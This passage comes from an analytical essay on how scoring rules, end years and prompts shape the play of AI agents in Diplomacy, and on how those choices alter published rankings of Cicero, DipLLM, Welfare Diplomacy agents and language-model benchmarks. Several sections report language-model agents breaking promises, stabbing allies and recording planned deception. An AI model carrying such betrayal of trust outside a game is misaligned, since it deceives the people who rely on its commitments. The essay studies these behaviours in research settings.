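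The rates of cooperation are much less likely to carry over to Diplomacy. In a prisoner's dilemma, a player defects by choosing a letter, and the prompt states how many points it will gain. In Diplomacy, a power has to find a centre it can reach, work out whether the defender will cover it, and perhaps persuade a third power to support the attack. An agent that doesn't stab in the final Fall turn may be loyal, have overlooked the date, or have failed to find a stab that worked. Results from the small games don't help distinguish these explanations, because defecting in those games takes no skill.

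Negotiation is another difference. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) let four models each send one non-binding word before choosing their actions. This raised cooperation from 0% to 96.7% in a stag hunt, where everyone does best if all four cooperate and nobody gains by defecting alone. In a ten-round public goods game where players could pay to punish one another, it raised contributions from 48% to 71% of the maximum, but average earnings fell from 184 to 128 tokens. Madmoun and Lahlou attribute this to the exploitation and punishment of models that signalled goodwill.

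A promise not to attack in the last Fall turn of a Diplomacy game is closer to the second case, because the player who makes it can gain by breaking it. More talk between agents might therefore produce more promises without making the last turn safer. Neither experiment's reported results show whether the effect of talking changed in the final round.

The same study suggests that notes carried from one game to the next can hurt an agent's play. In some groups, the models first played several three-round games, and another model wrote them a summary of the strategic lessons after each stage. These groups earned an average of 154 tokens in the ten-round game, compared with 212 for groups that had played no earlier games. When Madmoun and Lahlou replaced the lessons with neutral advice, earnings rose to 251, so the lessons themselves had lowered them. One model's stated reason for defecting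 in the first of the ten rounds was that mutual defection had dominated the earlier games. An agent that learned Diplomacy from games ending in 1905 might likewise betray its allies early in a game that runs to 1925.

Direct evidence from Diplomacy would be more conclusive than any of these comparisons, but nobody appears to have published a count of language models' stabs by the number of years remaining, or a comparison of the last Fall turn with the same turn in games that continue. Such a count would also have to account for the agents' objectives, because a last-turn stab helps an agent only under some of them.

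## Stating the objective in the prompt or the training reward

An agent can respond to a scoring rule only if it has been exposed to the rule. Researchers can reward the agent under the rule during training or describe the rule in the prompt. Cicero and its no-press predecessors learned their objective in training. Off-the-shelf language models get theirs from the prompt, in addition to whatever they have learned about Diplomacy from ordinary text.

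### How sum of squares became a training target

Paquette and colleagues used a mixed reward in 2019, but Gray and colleagues trained SearchBot on sum of squares in 2020, and Meta's researchers kept that rule for later agents. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a common scoring system and uses it for Diplodocus, a no-press agent. In a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, two versions of Diplodocus had higher average scores than anyone else who played more than two games. Cicero's league games also used sum of squares.

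Sum-of-squares scoring helps train a network to judge positions, because the network needs a target from every finished game and most games end without a solo. Solo-only scoring would give all seven powers zero in those games, while sum of squares gives every survivor a score that reflects how it did. The signal is still weak, because a final result is a very noisy guide to the value of a position years earlier in the game, and Bakhtin and colleagues had only about 100,000 final results from human games for Cicero. They therefore relied on self-play, in which the program plays many games against copies of itself.

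The scoring rule also had to fit the network's design. Cicero's value network predicts a final score for each of the seven powers, and its last step forces those scores to add up to 100%. That works for any rule that always divides a fixed total, including draw-size scoring and plain centre shares. The network can't represent solo-only scoring, where a draw scores zero for everyone, or a score that all seven powers can raise together.

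### How a value function turns the rule into moves

A value function takes a position and estimates each power's final score. Cicero first drew up a shortlist of up to 35 sets of orders for each power and predicted how likely the other players were to choose each one. It then tried its own candidates against samples of the others' orders, simulated the turn, and used the value network to score the resulting boards. It played the candidate with the highest total of:

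expected final share + 0.003 × ln(probability of the move under a model of human play)

The second term favours moves that people would probably make after the same conversation, but its weight is small. If the human model gives a stab a tenth of the probability of a quiet move, the stab's penalty relative to that move is 0.003 × ln 10, or about 0.7 percentage points. The last-Fall stab on the board of 12, 10, 7 and 5 centres gained 13.8 points under sum of squares, so that gain would far exceed the penalty, provided the stab was on the shortlist.

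Cicero gave human habit more weight when predicting the other players' moves, from 0.001 to 0.3 before an adjustment for uncertainty. At 0.3, the same tenfold difference in probability is worth 69 points, so Cicero would expect a player to follow human habit almost regardless of how many points a stab would gain. The model of human play came from webDiplomacy games, whose players had used several scoring rules and usually had no fixed final year. Cicero could therefore calculate its own gain from a last-turn stab correctly and still underestimate the chance that another player would try one.

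The scoring rule also affected Cicero's messages. Cicero wrote messages to match its planned moves, and a filter estimated how each message would change the other players' behaviour. The filter dropped messages that lowered the expected score of Cicero's planned move. In 127 test situations, experts preferred the accepted messages 62% of the time over those the filter rejected. A different scoring rule would have changed the filter's estimates, and so might have changed what Cicero revealed to its neighbours.

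It is harder for such a system to learn how breaking a promise can hurt it later. Cicero's value network took the board and recent orders as input but not the conversation, so a betrayal could lower its estimate only through effects visible on the board. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero didn't consider how its messages might affect its relationships later in the game. Its calculations reflected the timing model's yearly loss r, which stands for retaliation and lost help, only to the extent that positions like those after a stab tended to go badly in self-play.

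### The final year in training

A value function has to learn when the game ends as well as how it is scored. In the Diplodocus work, Bakhtin and colleagues set out the basic update, which an earlier no-press agent called DORA also used:

V(s) ← (1 − α)V(s) + α(r + γ × expected V of the next position)

Here V(s) is the estimated value of position s, α is the learning rate, r is any immediate reward (not the yearly loss in the timing model), and γ discounts later rewards. Each estimate moves towards the estimates for positions one turn later. The final score sets the value of the last position, and over many games it gradually affects the estimates for earlier turns.

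The end year of the practice games therefore influences every estimate. If practice stops after 1908, the network can learn that it should take an ally's undefended centre in Fall 1908. It also learns about the ally's retaliation if the games continue to 1912. The network needs information about the year as well, or it will give the same board the same value in 1903 and 1908. A discount factor below 1 also changes the estimates, because it is equivalent to a constant chance at each step that the game will stop with nothing scored.

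Diplodocus's games could end at a turn limit, which counted as a draw and gave each power its sum-of-squares share. The self-play section of Cicero's supplement explains how the networks learned but doesn't give the game year in which practice games ended. Cicero's training method alone therefore doesn't show how well it had learned to play for league games that ended in 1908.

Searching one turn ahead can partly make up for training on the wrong end year. In the last Fall, the software can apply the scoring formula directly to the simulated final boards instead of relying on the network's estimate. This corrects play in the final turn but not in earlier years. An agent trained for games ending in 1912 would still pass up the 1905 stab that is worthwhile in the timing model when play ends in 1908.

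### An agent trained on the wrong rule

Suppose an agent has learned sum-of-squares scoring perfectly but enters a game with draw-size scoring. For the earlier sample board of 15, 10, 5, 3 and 1 centres, the table shows how much the agent's choices would lower its score under draw-size scoring.

| The agent's position and option | Its choice under sum of squares | Cost under draw-size scoring |
|---|---|---|
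| Leader: 40% chance of a solo, otherwise nothing | Keep the draw, worth 62.5% | 20 points |
| 3 centres: take one from the power with 5, with a 40% risk that the leader solos | Attack, for an average of 2.7% instead of 2.5% | 8 points |
| 10 centres: take one from the leader, or the smallest power's last one | Attack the leader | 5 points |

The agent would be too cautious as a leader and too reckless as a small power. An observer who knew only the draw-size rule might think it unambitious in one game and treacherous in another, although it was pursuing the same objective in both. An agent trained on draw-size scoring would make different mistakes under sum of squares, such as leaving an ally's undefended centres alone on the last turn.

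SearchBot played for sum of squares, but still earned nearly twice the par score in games where a human host picked the scoring rule. Good tactics evidently made up for any mismatch between the two rules against those opponents. Measuring how many points SearchBot lost to the mismatch would require a second SearchBot trained on the host's rule.

### More aggressive instructions

Changing a prompt takes much less compute than retraining a network. Duffy and colleagues noticed that language models often ordered their units to hold, or stay in place, when an attack would have been more useful. They wrote three increasingly aggressive prompts and measured how often Mistral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model, still ordered units to hold.

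| Instructions | Main change | Hold orders |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None | 58.9% |
| Version 1 | Support your own attacks first, then your allies' | 45.8% |
| Version 2 | Most holds are wasted turns, and even failed attacks are useful | 40.8% |
| Version 3 | Absolute language, numerical targets and more examples of support orders | 24.1% |

With the third version, 66.1% of Mistral-Small's orders were moves. Devstral-Small, another 24-billion-parameter model, played France and won 9 out of 10 games with these instructions, up from 3 out of 10 with the baseline. It also captured nearly twice as many centres. If the instructions had made no difference, a gap in wins at least this large would occur by chance about 2% of the time. With only ten games per version, the size of the improvement is very uncertain.

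The trials don't isolate the effect of a stated objective. The published excerpts mostly give tactical advice, and the third version also gave the model more examples to copy. In a separate test that replayed a single turn many times, Duffy and colleagues found that explaining support orders with 12 examples raised Devstral-Small's rate of successful orders, even though the prompt's language was no more aggressive. Part of the improvement with the third version may therefore have come from showing the model how to write orders.

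One line in the third version came close to setting a new objective. It required the model to list the centres it would capture and to name at least one. An agent that follows this instruction has to plan a capture every time, even when it would do better to guard its own centres or keep an alliance. This is closer to a demand for steady growth than to any of the main scoring rules.

Duffy and colleagues counted broken promises, but they compared four models and not the versions of the instructions, so their counts don't show whether the aggressive instructions also led to more betrayal. More attacks don't necessarily mean more betrayal, because a player can attack an open enemy as well as an ally.

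### What the benchmark's agents knew

For their main benchmark, Duffy and colleagues went back to the baseline prompts, which they considered less likely to bias the models. But even these set world domination through 18 centres as the goal, advised aggressive expansion and discouraged holds. An agent's frequent attacks on its neighbours were therefore partly a result of its instructions.

The board description given to the agents included the game's final year. None of the published baseline prompts mentions the Game Score. An agent with 12 centres in 1925 therefore knew that the game was about to end, but had no reason to think that a thirteenth centre would help.

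The models also wrote part of their own instructions. After each negotiation, a model summarised what had happened and updated its goals, which the software put into later prompts. A model playing France that had been told to take 18 centres might write "hold the line against Germany" and then be given that as its current goal. To know an agent's goals in 1915, researchers need the prompt from that year as well as the one from 1901.

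In the same summary, the model had to list the moves it had agreed to and state whether it intended to carry them out. This gives researchers a useful record of planned deception. But it also reminds the model every turn that it can break an agreement, so the benchmark can't measure how often models would have thought of doing so unprompted.

### Welfare Diplomacy

Welfare Diplomacy is the clearest case of a changed objective. Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues designed this variant in *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023) so that all seven players could gain by cooperating. Each year, a power earns Welfare Points equal to its centres minus its units, and each player tries to maximise its own total. The game runs for a fixed number of years instead of ending when a player reaches 18 centres.

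A power with five centres and two units earns three points that year. If the powers divided the 34 centres as equally as possible in 1901 and disbanded every unit that winter, six of them would finish a ten-year game with 50 points and the seventh with 40. But a power without units can't defend its centres against a neighbour that keeps an army.

Mukobi and colleagues ran five games per condition, each normally lasting ten years, with three rounds of messages per turn. In each game, copies of one model played all seven powers. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, the strongest models, earned more welfare than a policy of random moves, while several weaker models did no better than random or did worse. Agents took far fewer centres from one another in Welfare Diplomacy than in the standard game. In the GPT-4 games the researchers examined, the players occupied neutral centres, soon began to disband and never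 rearmed.

This result shows the combined effect of several changes. Both the rules and the scoring differed, since a player in the standard game normally can't disband a unit it could keep and would earn nothing by doing so. The prompts also differed. In Welfare Diplomacy, the agents received the scoring formula, the final year and a hint that a power with strong peaceful alliances might do well to disband some units. In the standard game, they were told how many years remained but received no goal or scoring rule. The comparison therefore can't separate the formula's effect on peace from the hint's.

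The word "welfare" might itself have encouraged peaceful play, so the researchers tried a prompt that called the points "Oppression Points" and described them as a measure of how much a power had invested in controlling its citizens. This was one of 11 changes they tested to see which parts of the prompt mattered. They ran the full set only on Claude Instant 1.2, which earned less welfare than random play under every version, so the results are weak evidence about models that could play the game well.

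### Agents that were easy to exploit

Copies of one model may stay at peace only because none of them tries to exploit the others. Mukobi and colleagues tested this by replacing one or two players with exploiters. Each exploiter began as an ordinary GPT-4 agent. After three years, or sooner if the other players had only ten units left in total, it switched to a program trained by reinforcement learning to play standard no-press Diplomacy. Once it had more than ten centres or only two years remained, it switched back to GPT-4, which disbanded its units and collected the points.

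A single exploiter could profit at the others' expense. In one game, England still described Germany as committed to welfare and non-aggression after Germany had captured an English home centre and built three new units. In another, Turkey lost every centre to Russia and concluded that disbanding all its units had maximised its points. The agents rarely defended themselves or organised a joint response.

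The measured size of the gain is less reliable because the researchers tried the single exploiter once in each of five countries and reported the largest gain. The result shows that a defector could profit, but not how much a typical defector would gain.

The exploiters also allow a rare comparison between instructions and training. Mukobi and colleagues first tried prompting language models to exploit the others, but this was much less effective than using the trained program because the prompted models lacked the skill to conquer their neighbours. The trained program could conquer, but it was trained on standard Diplomacy, which never rewards a player for disarming, so the researchers had to hand control back to GPT-4 to score well.

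Before anyone had played the variant, the researchers asked Diplomacy players for their opinions of it. Those who replied thought it extremely unlikely that all seven players would make an early agreement and keep it, and they still expected stabs near the end. GPT-4's steady disarmament therefore shouldn't be taken as evidence of how experienced players would behave under these rules.

### When disarmament can last

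Mukobi and colleagues also proved that peace can be stable in a simplified version of the game. Each player starts with one unit in one home centre. Every home centre borders its own neutral centre, and all the neutral centres border one another. In the first year, everyone takes the nearest neutral centre, then waits until the winter of year k, when they all disband. If anyone cheats, the others rearm and seize the cheat's centres.

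Each player owns two centres, so it earns one point a year while it keeps its unit and two points a year from year k onward. In a game of T years, that adds up to:

2T − k + 1

Everyone prefers to disarm early, because disarming in the first year of a ten-year game earns each player 20 points, while waiting until the last winter earns 11. By the theorem, with at least six players, the plan is a Nash equilibrium for every year k except T − 2, meaning that no player can gain by being the only one to depart from it.

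In a ten-year game, the exception is year 8. The table compares a player that disarms on schedule with one that keeps its unit and builds another.

| Year | Points for disarming | Points for cheating | What the cheat does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 0 | Keeps two units |
| 9 | 2 | 3 | Takes two more centres and disbands one unit |
| 10 | 2 | 4 | Holds four centres and disbands the other unit |
| Total | 6 | 7 | |

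The other players can rebuild only in the winter of year 9, which is too late to stop the cheat from gaining. If the game had an eleventh year, they could take all its centres, leaving it with 7 points instead of the 8 it would have earned by being honest. If the players disarm in year 9 instead, a cheat has only one year to recover the points it gave up by staying armed, and at best breaks even. If they disarm in year 10, no time remains for an attack. Disarmament therefore fails only when the game lasts long enough for a cheat to gain but ends before the others can punish it.

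The proof depends on players being willing to punish a cheat, but punishing one means rebuilding units, each of which takes away a point. Mukobi and colleagues note that players might prefer not to carry out a threat to punish after someone cheats. Their GPT-4 agents seldom made such threats, so the peace in their experiments didn't depend on the deterrence that makes peace stable in the theorem.

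### A square-root score

Changing the score alone would make a cleaner experiment. Mukobi and colleagues considered keeping standard Diplomacy's moves and builds, stopping after a fixed number of turns, and giving each power the square root of its centre count. Each extra centre would add less to the score than the one before it. A power with 5 centres would gain 0.21 points by rising to 6 and lose 0.24 by falling to 4, so it would need about a 53% chance of success to justify risking one centre to gain another.

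If each power scored the square root of its centre count, the total score would not be fixed, because an equal division of centres gives a higher total than an unequal one. A power with 10 centres that took another's last centre would gain 0.15 points, while the victim would lose a whole point. Sum-of-squares scoring has the opposite bias, towards unequal divisions.

The researchers expected agents under this rule to occupy the neutral centres and then keep their units in place until near the end. They rejected the rule because doing nothing takes less cooperative skill than arranging a safe disarmament. For a study of betrayal, though, that simplicity could be an advantage. An experimenter could run the same game under square-root and sum-of-squares scoring, with the same end year and the same advice, and attribute any difference in behaviour to the scoring.

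Square-root scoring discourages risky attacks, but it would not prevent last-turn stabs, which are safe because nobody has time to retaliate. On the board of 12, 10, 7 and 5, a power that goes from 10 centres to 12 on the last turn gains 0.30 points.

### What to tell the agent

The benchmark and the two versions of the GPT-4 experiment gave their agents quite different information:

| Agents | Stated goal | Stated end | Scoring formula |
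|---|---|---|---|
| Duffy and colleagues, baseline | Control 18 centres | Final year | Not given |
| Mukobi and colleagues, Welfare Diplomacy | Maximise your own Welfare Points | Final year and years left | Given |
| Mukobi and colleagues, standard Diplomacy | None | Years left | Not given |

Giving the agent the formula and the end year comes closest to the calculations in the earlier sections. The experiment then measures how well an agent pursues a known incentive. The experimenter can check the agent's arithmetic by asking it to score two or three finished boards before the game starts. This check matters more for sum of squares than for draw-size scoring, because under sum of squares an agent needs every power's centre count to calculate its own share.

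A goal stated in words is easier to follow, but the results then depend on how the agent interprets it as well as how it plays. "Control 18 centres" is solo-only scoring. "Finish with as many centres as you can" is supply-centre scoring, but it leaves out what happens if another player solos. "Win if you can, and otherwise share a draw with as few players as possible" ranks the outcomes but leaves each model to decide how much risk to take for a win. If the prompt also includes tactical advice, such as to avoid holding, a model may attack because of the advice rather than the goal.

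Without a stated objective, the experiment measures the model's default assumptions about the goal of Diplomacy. GPT-4 agents in the standard game moved into their neighbours' territory and described the attacks as defensive, but they fought far less than people usually do. They may have been poor at conquest, been reluctant to attempt it, or treated survival as sufficient. Omitting the objective is useful for studying default behaviour, but it makes skill hard to compare because one model may be playing for a solo win while another settles for a draw.

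## How the choice of score changes published results and rankings

Researchers choose how to score an agent's results, whatever objective the agent itself pursues. To interpret the score, readers need to know the scoring rule, the end year, the opponents and the number of games averaged. Changing one of these can reverse the ranking of two agents, even if both make the same moves.

### What Cicero's average shows

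Bakhtin and colleagues entered Cicero in 40 online league games between August and October 2022. Each negotiation turn lasted five minutes, and play stopped after the game year 1908. Under sum-of-squares scoring, Cicero averaged 25.8% of the points, compared with 12.4% for its 82 human opponents. An equal split among seven players would give each 14.3%.

The opponents' average adds no information because it can be calculated from Cicero's. The seven scores in a game always add up to 100%, so if Cicero averages 25.8%, the other six players must average (100 − 25.8) / 6 = 12.4%. Cicero scored 2.1 times as much as its opponents but only 1.8 times par (14.3%), because every point it gained also lowered their average. Any agent that averages 25% under such a rule scores twice as much as its average opponent.

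Cicero's average score also doesn't show how many solos it won. Its total over 40 games was worth 10.3 solos, so it could have won ten solos and scored almost nothing in the other 30 games. It could also have won no solos and usually finished with about ten centres, which earn 27.8% on the sample board of 15, 10, 5, 3 and 1. Neither the article's results section nor its table of players' scores gives the number of solos. The table does show that 59 of the 82 human players, the ones who played three games or fewer, had no solos. One solo in three games would have given a player an average of at least 33%, and nobody with three games averaged more than 16.2%. The best score among people who played once was 49.2%, below the 100% for a solo.

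The average is weak evidence about longer games, because a 1908 limit leaves little time for a solo. If a power has ten centres when play stops, nobody can tell whether it would have won, shared a draw or collapsed.

Cicero's rank depends on which players are included. It came 10th of all 83 participants, but six of the nine above it had played only one game. It came fourth of the 46 who played more than once, and second of the 19 who played at least five games. The person in first place among those 19 averaged 35.1% over 11 games. That average allows for at most three solos (27% of the games), while Cicero's allows for at most 25%. Either could have come first under solo-only scoring.

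Luck also affects the rankings. Bakhtin and colleagues ran 280 simulated games in which Cicero played against six copies of a program that imitates people, and its average score had a margin of 1.7 points. If that margin is a standard error and scores in the league games varied as much, the standard error is about 4.5 points for Cicero's league average and about 8.6 for the top player's. Chance would then be unlikely to explain Cicero's lead over par, but it could easily explain the gap between first and second place.

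### A constructed reversal between scoring rules

Two invented agents, P and Q, illustrate how much information an average score can leave out. P solos in 25% of its games and loses all its centres in the rest. Q never solos but always finishes with 9 centres, in games where the five surviving powers hold 9, 9, 8, 5 and 3. The table gives their average scores.

| Score | P | Q | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
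| Solo-only | 25% | 0% | P |
| Draw-size | 25% | 20% | P |
| Supply-centre, with solo clause | 25% | 26.5% | Q |
| Supply-centre, no solo clause | 13.2% | 26.5% | Q |
| Sum-of-squares | 25% | 31.2% | Q |
| Sum-of-squares, best three of six games | 48.6% | 31.2% | P |

Under any rule that gives a solo winner all the points, P's average equals its solo rate, so P leads whenever that rate is higher than Q's share of the draw. P would lead only under solo-only scoring if it soloed in 15% of its games, but under every rule with a solo clause if it soloed in 35%.

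The last row of the table uses the format of a tournament within Cicero's league. The 21 participants could each play up to six games, and the organisers ranked them by the average of their best three. Cicero came first. This format ignores a player's worst games, so it favours agents with very uneven results. P averages about one and a half solos in six games, and most of its eliminations don't count. P therefore overtakes Q, even though each game is still scored by sum of squares.

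Uneven results also make an average less reliable. Over 40 games, the standard error of P's average is 6.8 points, while Q's is zero. P would finish ahead of Q under plain sum of squares in about 18% of 40-game experiments, although Q has the higher long-run average.

### The same score against different opponents

An agent's average score depends on its opponents as much as on the scoring rule. Bakhtin and colleagues used sum of squares and a 1908 limit in all their simulations, and changed only the agents. Cicero averaged 32% against six copies of the imitation program. A more talkative version, which sent about four times as many messages, averaged 50.4% against the same opponents. Against six copies of the ordinary Cicero, the talkative version averaged only 15.7%, which is hard to distinguish from par.

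The researchers' explanation is that players in the human data who exchange many friendly messages also tend to treat each other well, so the imitation program learned to be friendly towards anyone who wrote to it often. The 50.4% therefore mostly measures how easy the imitation program was to exploit.

Two of the value functions that the team tested swapped rank depending on which agents they played. One was trained assuming that players would coordinate their moves, and the other assuming that they would act independently. Against six agents that coordinated, the first averaged 55% and the second 47%. In a mixed group of agents that chose their moves independently, the first averaged 22% and the second 26%, so a table with only one of these tests would have misled readers about the other.

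### What goes into the Game Score

Duffy and colleagues' Game Score is the sum of the years a power survives, the supply centres it holds at the end and, if it wins, the years left before the 1925 limit. The table breaks down the score for some possible results for France, counting years from 1900.

| Result | Years | Centres | Winner's bonus | Game Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solo in 1915 with 18 centres | 25 | 18 | 10 | 53 |
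| Solo in 1925 with 18 centres | 25 | 18 | 0 | 43 |
| Survives with 17 centres | 25 | 17 | 0 | 42 |
| Survives with its original 3 centres | 25 | 3 | 0 | 28 |
| Survives with 1 centre | 25 | 1 | 0 | 26 |
| Loses its last centre in 1910 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The score rewards survival heavily. Holding one centre until 1925 earns 16 points more than elimination in 1910, the same as the difference between finishing with one centre and finishing with 17.

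In an appendix by Duffy and colleagues, average scores run from 29.4 for Gemma 3 12B to 41.2 for OpenAI's o3. The lowest average is only 1.4 points above the score of a France that never gains or loses a centre. An agent could average 41.2 by always finishing with about 16 centres, or by soloing in 1915 in half its games and surviving with about four centres in the others. The margin around o3's average suggests a mixture of results like the second case, since it is 3.1 points, compared with close to 1 for the weakest models, and a consistent 16 centres would have produced hardly any spread.

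The top six models all scored between 38.1 and 41.2, with margins of error of 2.5 to 3.7 points, so their order is uncertain. Ratios between Game Scores are also meaningless, because the starting year is arbitrary. An average of 41.2 is 40% higher than 29.4, but counting from year 0 would change these scores to 1941.2 and 1929.4, which are still 11.8 points apart but differ by less than 1%.

The Game Score also has no par, because the seven players' scores don't add up to a fixed total that could be divided by seven. The benchmark reports the score only for France, playing against six copies of Devstral-Small, so the most useful baseline would be Devstral-Small's own score as France against the same opponents.

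Duffy and colleagues support their ranking by comparing it with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes between chatbots' answers. The correlation across 12 models was 0.65. This suggests that the Game Score reflects some general ability, but it doesn't show that a year of survival should be worth one centre. A score with different weights might correlate just as well and rank the models differently.

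### When somebody else wins

The Game Score formula has no special rule for solo wins. It counts a power's years up to its elimination or the limit, whichever comes first. Suppose Germany solos in 1912 while France has 8 centres. France was never eliminated, so on a literal reading it scores 25 + 8 = 33, as if it had held those 8 centres until 1925. If France had only one centre, it would benefit from an early German win, because it would be sure of 26 points, whereas it might be eliminated if play continued.

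The software might instead stop counting years when the game ends. France would then score 12 + 8 = 20, so Germany's win would lower France's score by 13 points. A solo in 1915 would score 15 + 18 + 10 = 43, the same as a solo in any other year, because the bonus would only make up for the years not played. Since 43 would be close to the maximum, o3's average of 41.2 would mean that it won or nearly won almost every game.

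The published definition supports the literal reading. Duffy and colleagues have released their code, and anyone who reuses the score should check how the code treats games that end early.

### A constructed reversal between end years

Duffy and colleagues suggest that a later final year might separate the models more clearly. It would also change what the score rewards. Take two more invented agents. P solos in 1915 with 18 centres in 60% of its games and loses its last centre in 1908 in the other 40%. Q always survives to the limit with 11 centres. On the literal reading, their average Game Scores are:

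| Final year | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| 1925 | 0.6 × 53 + 0.4 × 8 = 35 | 25 + 11 = 36 |
| 1930 | 0.6 × 63 + 0.4 × 8 = 41 | 30 + 11 = 41 |
| 1935 | 0.6 × 73 + 0.4 × 8 = 47 | 35 + 11 = 46 |

All of P's games are over by 1915, so the later limit can't affect how it plays. Each year added to the limit still adds two points to a solo, one for survival and one for the bonus, and none to an elimination. P therefore gains 1.2 points on average for each added year while Q gains one, and P overtakes Q when the limit reaches 1930.

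This reversal disappears if the software stops counting a winner's years when it wins. P would then average 29 with a 1925 limit and 35 with a 1935 limit, and Q would lead under both limits.

### DipLLM and reversals in published tables

Researchers can avoid depending on a single measure by reporting several. *DipLLM* (Xu, Chai and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model with 8 billion parameters trained to play no-press Diplomacy. The paper reports the model's sum-of-squares score and how often the model won, had the most centres, survived without winning, or lost all its centres. In each game, one agent played against six copies of another. The table gives the averages for a group of five agents.

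| Agent | Sum-of-squares | Won | Most centres | Survived | Defeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DipLLM | 23.0% | 22.3% | 29.3% | 50.3% | 27.4% |
| Cicero | 20.8% | 20.5% | 28.7% | 50.1% | 29.4% |
| DNVI | 6.6% | 4.3% | 5.0% | 35.8% | 59.9% |
| DORA | 5.7% | 4.7% | 3.9% | 33.0% | 62.3% |
| DipNet | 1.8% | 1.1% | 1.1% | 30.1% | 68.8% |

"Cicero" here means its trained network playing without exchanging messages or searching ahead, so these results don't compare DipLLM with the complete program that played in the league.

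DORA, which learned entirely from self-play, won slightly more often than DNVI, which started from human games, but DNVI did better on all the other measures. DORA would therefore rank third in a paper that reported only wins, but fourth in one that reported only sum of squares.

The gap in wins is 0.4 percentage points. The table gives a standard error of 0.1 for each win rate, which would make the gap larger than chance usually produces. But DORA's standard error for survival is about six times its standard error for wins, and simple sampling from the same games would make it only about twice as large, so the reported errors may be unreliable. The reversal is therefore a good example of how the choice of score can change a ranking, but weaker evidence that DORA wins more often.

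A second table compares DipLLM with three general-purpose language models and contains a much larger reversal:

| Agent | Sum-of-squares | Won | Survived | Defeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DipLLM | 60.7% | 69.7% | 27.1% | 3.2% |
| o3-mini | 16.3% | 13.9% | 51.9% | 34.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 14.6% | 10.8% | 49.3% | 39.9% |
| GPT-4o | 3.7% | 1.8% | 40.2% | 57.9% |

An arrow in the original table marks a higher survival rate as better. DipLLM ranks last on this measure because the column excludes its wins. Adding wins back gives DipLLM 96.8% and o3-mini 65.8%, and the ranking then matches the other columns. A survival rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it includes wins.

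This table also shows that two papers can use "sum of squares" for different rules. DipLLM won 69.7% of its games but averaged 60.7%. If a solo scored 100%, as in Cicero's league, its average would be at least 69.7%. Xu and colleagues evidently give a solo winner only its share of the squares, which can be as low as 56% for 18 centres, and give the losers their shares too. DipLLM's 60.7% and Cicero's 25.8% in the league therefore reflect different scoring rules, as well as different opponents and formats.

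The original table's "most centres" column is harder to interpret. It lists 68.2% for DipLLM. If the column includes wins, the figure should be at least 69.7%. If it excludes them, the figure can't be higher than 27.1%, the share of games DipLLM survived without winning. Since 68.2% fits neither definition, the column isn't a reliable basis for a ranking.

The choice of score can also change whether an agent appears stronger than its opponents. Xu and colleagues write that DipLLM's win rate against six copies of Cicero stayed above 14.3%, the level they treat as equal performance. In an appendix, they report that DipLLM playing without search against Cicero had a sum-of-squares score of 16.7%, which is above that level, but a win rate of 13.1%, which is below it.

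Part of the problem is that the average win rate can be below one seventh, because a game can end without a winner. The average sum-of-squares score is always one seventh because the shares add up to 100%. If a third of games had no winner, seven equal agents would each win 9.5% of the time, and 13.1% would be a good result. The 13.1% may also be a misprint, since the win, survival and defeat rates in that row add up to 98.5%, while each of the two rows below adds up to 100%.

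### Cogplomacy's shares and ratings

Softmax's *Cogplomacy* is an ongoing league for prompts. Claude models play all seven powers, and each entrant supplies the instructions for one of them. The ranking therefore compares strategies written by people more than it compares models.

The games use supply-centre scoring with a solo clause. As Softmax points out, a player who hands centres to an ally at the end of a game loses as much score as the ally gains. A power that gives away five centres, for example, loses 14.7 percentage points to its ally. This discourages gifts, but an entrant who cared about the ally's result could still make one, so the league conceals the entrants' identities. Players know each other only by country, and the countries change between games.

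The league table ranks entrants by a rating instead of their average share. In one published table of seven entrants, the ratings ranged from 850 to 1158. Unlike a plain average, a rating can adjust for the strength of the opponents. The two may also rank entrants differently if the rating depends on who finished ahead of whom.

Suppose two entrants, A and B, meet in three games. A finishes with 9 centres to B's 8 in the first two, and B solos in the third. A rating based only on finishing order would favour A, who finished ahead twice, even though A's average share is 17.6% and B's is 49%. Readers would need to know how the league calculates its rating before treating first place as evidence of the highest average score.

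Cogplomacy also records betrayals. A player can attach a formal pledge to its messages, such as a promise to keep the peace, stay out of a province or support someone. The software checks each pledge against the player's orders and records a broken pledge as a stab. This makes the count objective, but it leaves out promises made only in ordinary language.

### Ranking models by broken promises

Duffy and colleagues used GPT-4o to find promises in France's messages and check them against the orders that followed. They did this for eight games with each of four models. Kimi K2 had the highest average rate of broken promises, at 51.2%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest, at 35.2%. Their Game Scores were almost the same, at 40.6 and 39.5, so a ranking by Game Score would not show this large difference in reliability.

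The ranking by broken promises also depends on what the models promised. The table compares Kimi K2 with Mistral-Small.

| Type of promise | Share of Kimi K2's promises | Broken by Kimi K2 | Share of Mistral-Small's promises | Broken by Mistral-Small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence | 13.3% | 49.3% | 27.8% | 28.7% |
| Neutrality | 30.4% | 29.9% | 31.9% | 23.2% |
| Joint attack | 47.9% | 61.6% | 5.4% | 78.1% |
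| Support | 8.4% | 71.8% | 35.0% | 76.0% |

Weighted by how many promises of each type a model made, these figures give an overall broken-promise rate of 51.2% for Kimi K2 and 46.2% for Mistral-Small. But almost half of Kimi K2's promises were to join an attack, a type that all four models often broke. If Mistral-Small had made the same mix of promises as Kimi K2 and broken each type at its own rate, its overall rate would have been 54.7%, and it would have looked less reliable than Kimi K2.

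That calculation relies heavily on Mistral-Small's promises to attack, which made up only about one in 20 of its promises, so the 78.1% is imprecise. A safer conclusion is that Kimi K2 more often broke promises to leave others alone or defend them, while Mistral-Small more often failed to give help it had promised. The first kind of broken promise matters more for a study of stabs.

Some of the broken promises may not have been betrayals. The judge counted a failure to act as a broken promise, and the game engine rejected between 6% and 14% of the benchmarked models' orders as invalid. A model that promised support and then wrote the order incorrectly would therefore count as having broken its promise. The judge was also not fully consistent. When Duffy and colleagues ran it at three temperature settings on 50 messages, the versions agreed 84% of the time, which is only moderate agreement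 after allowing for chance.

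## Testing whether a finding survives a change of rule or end year

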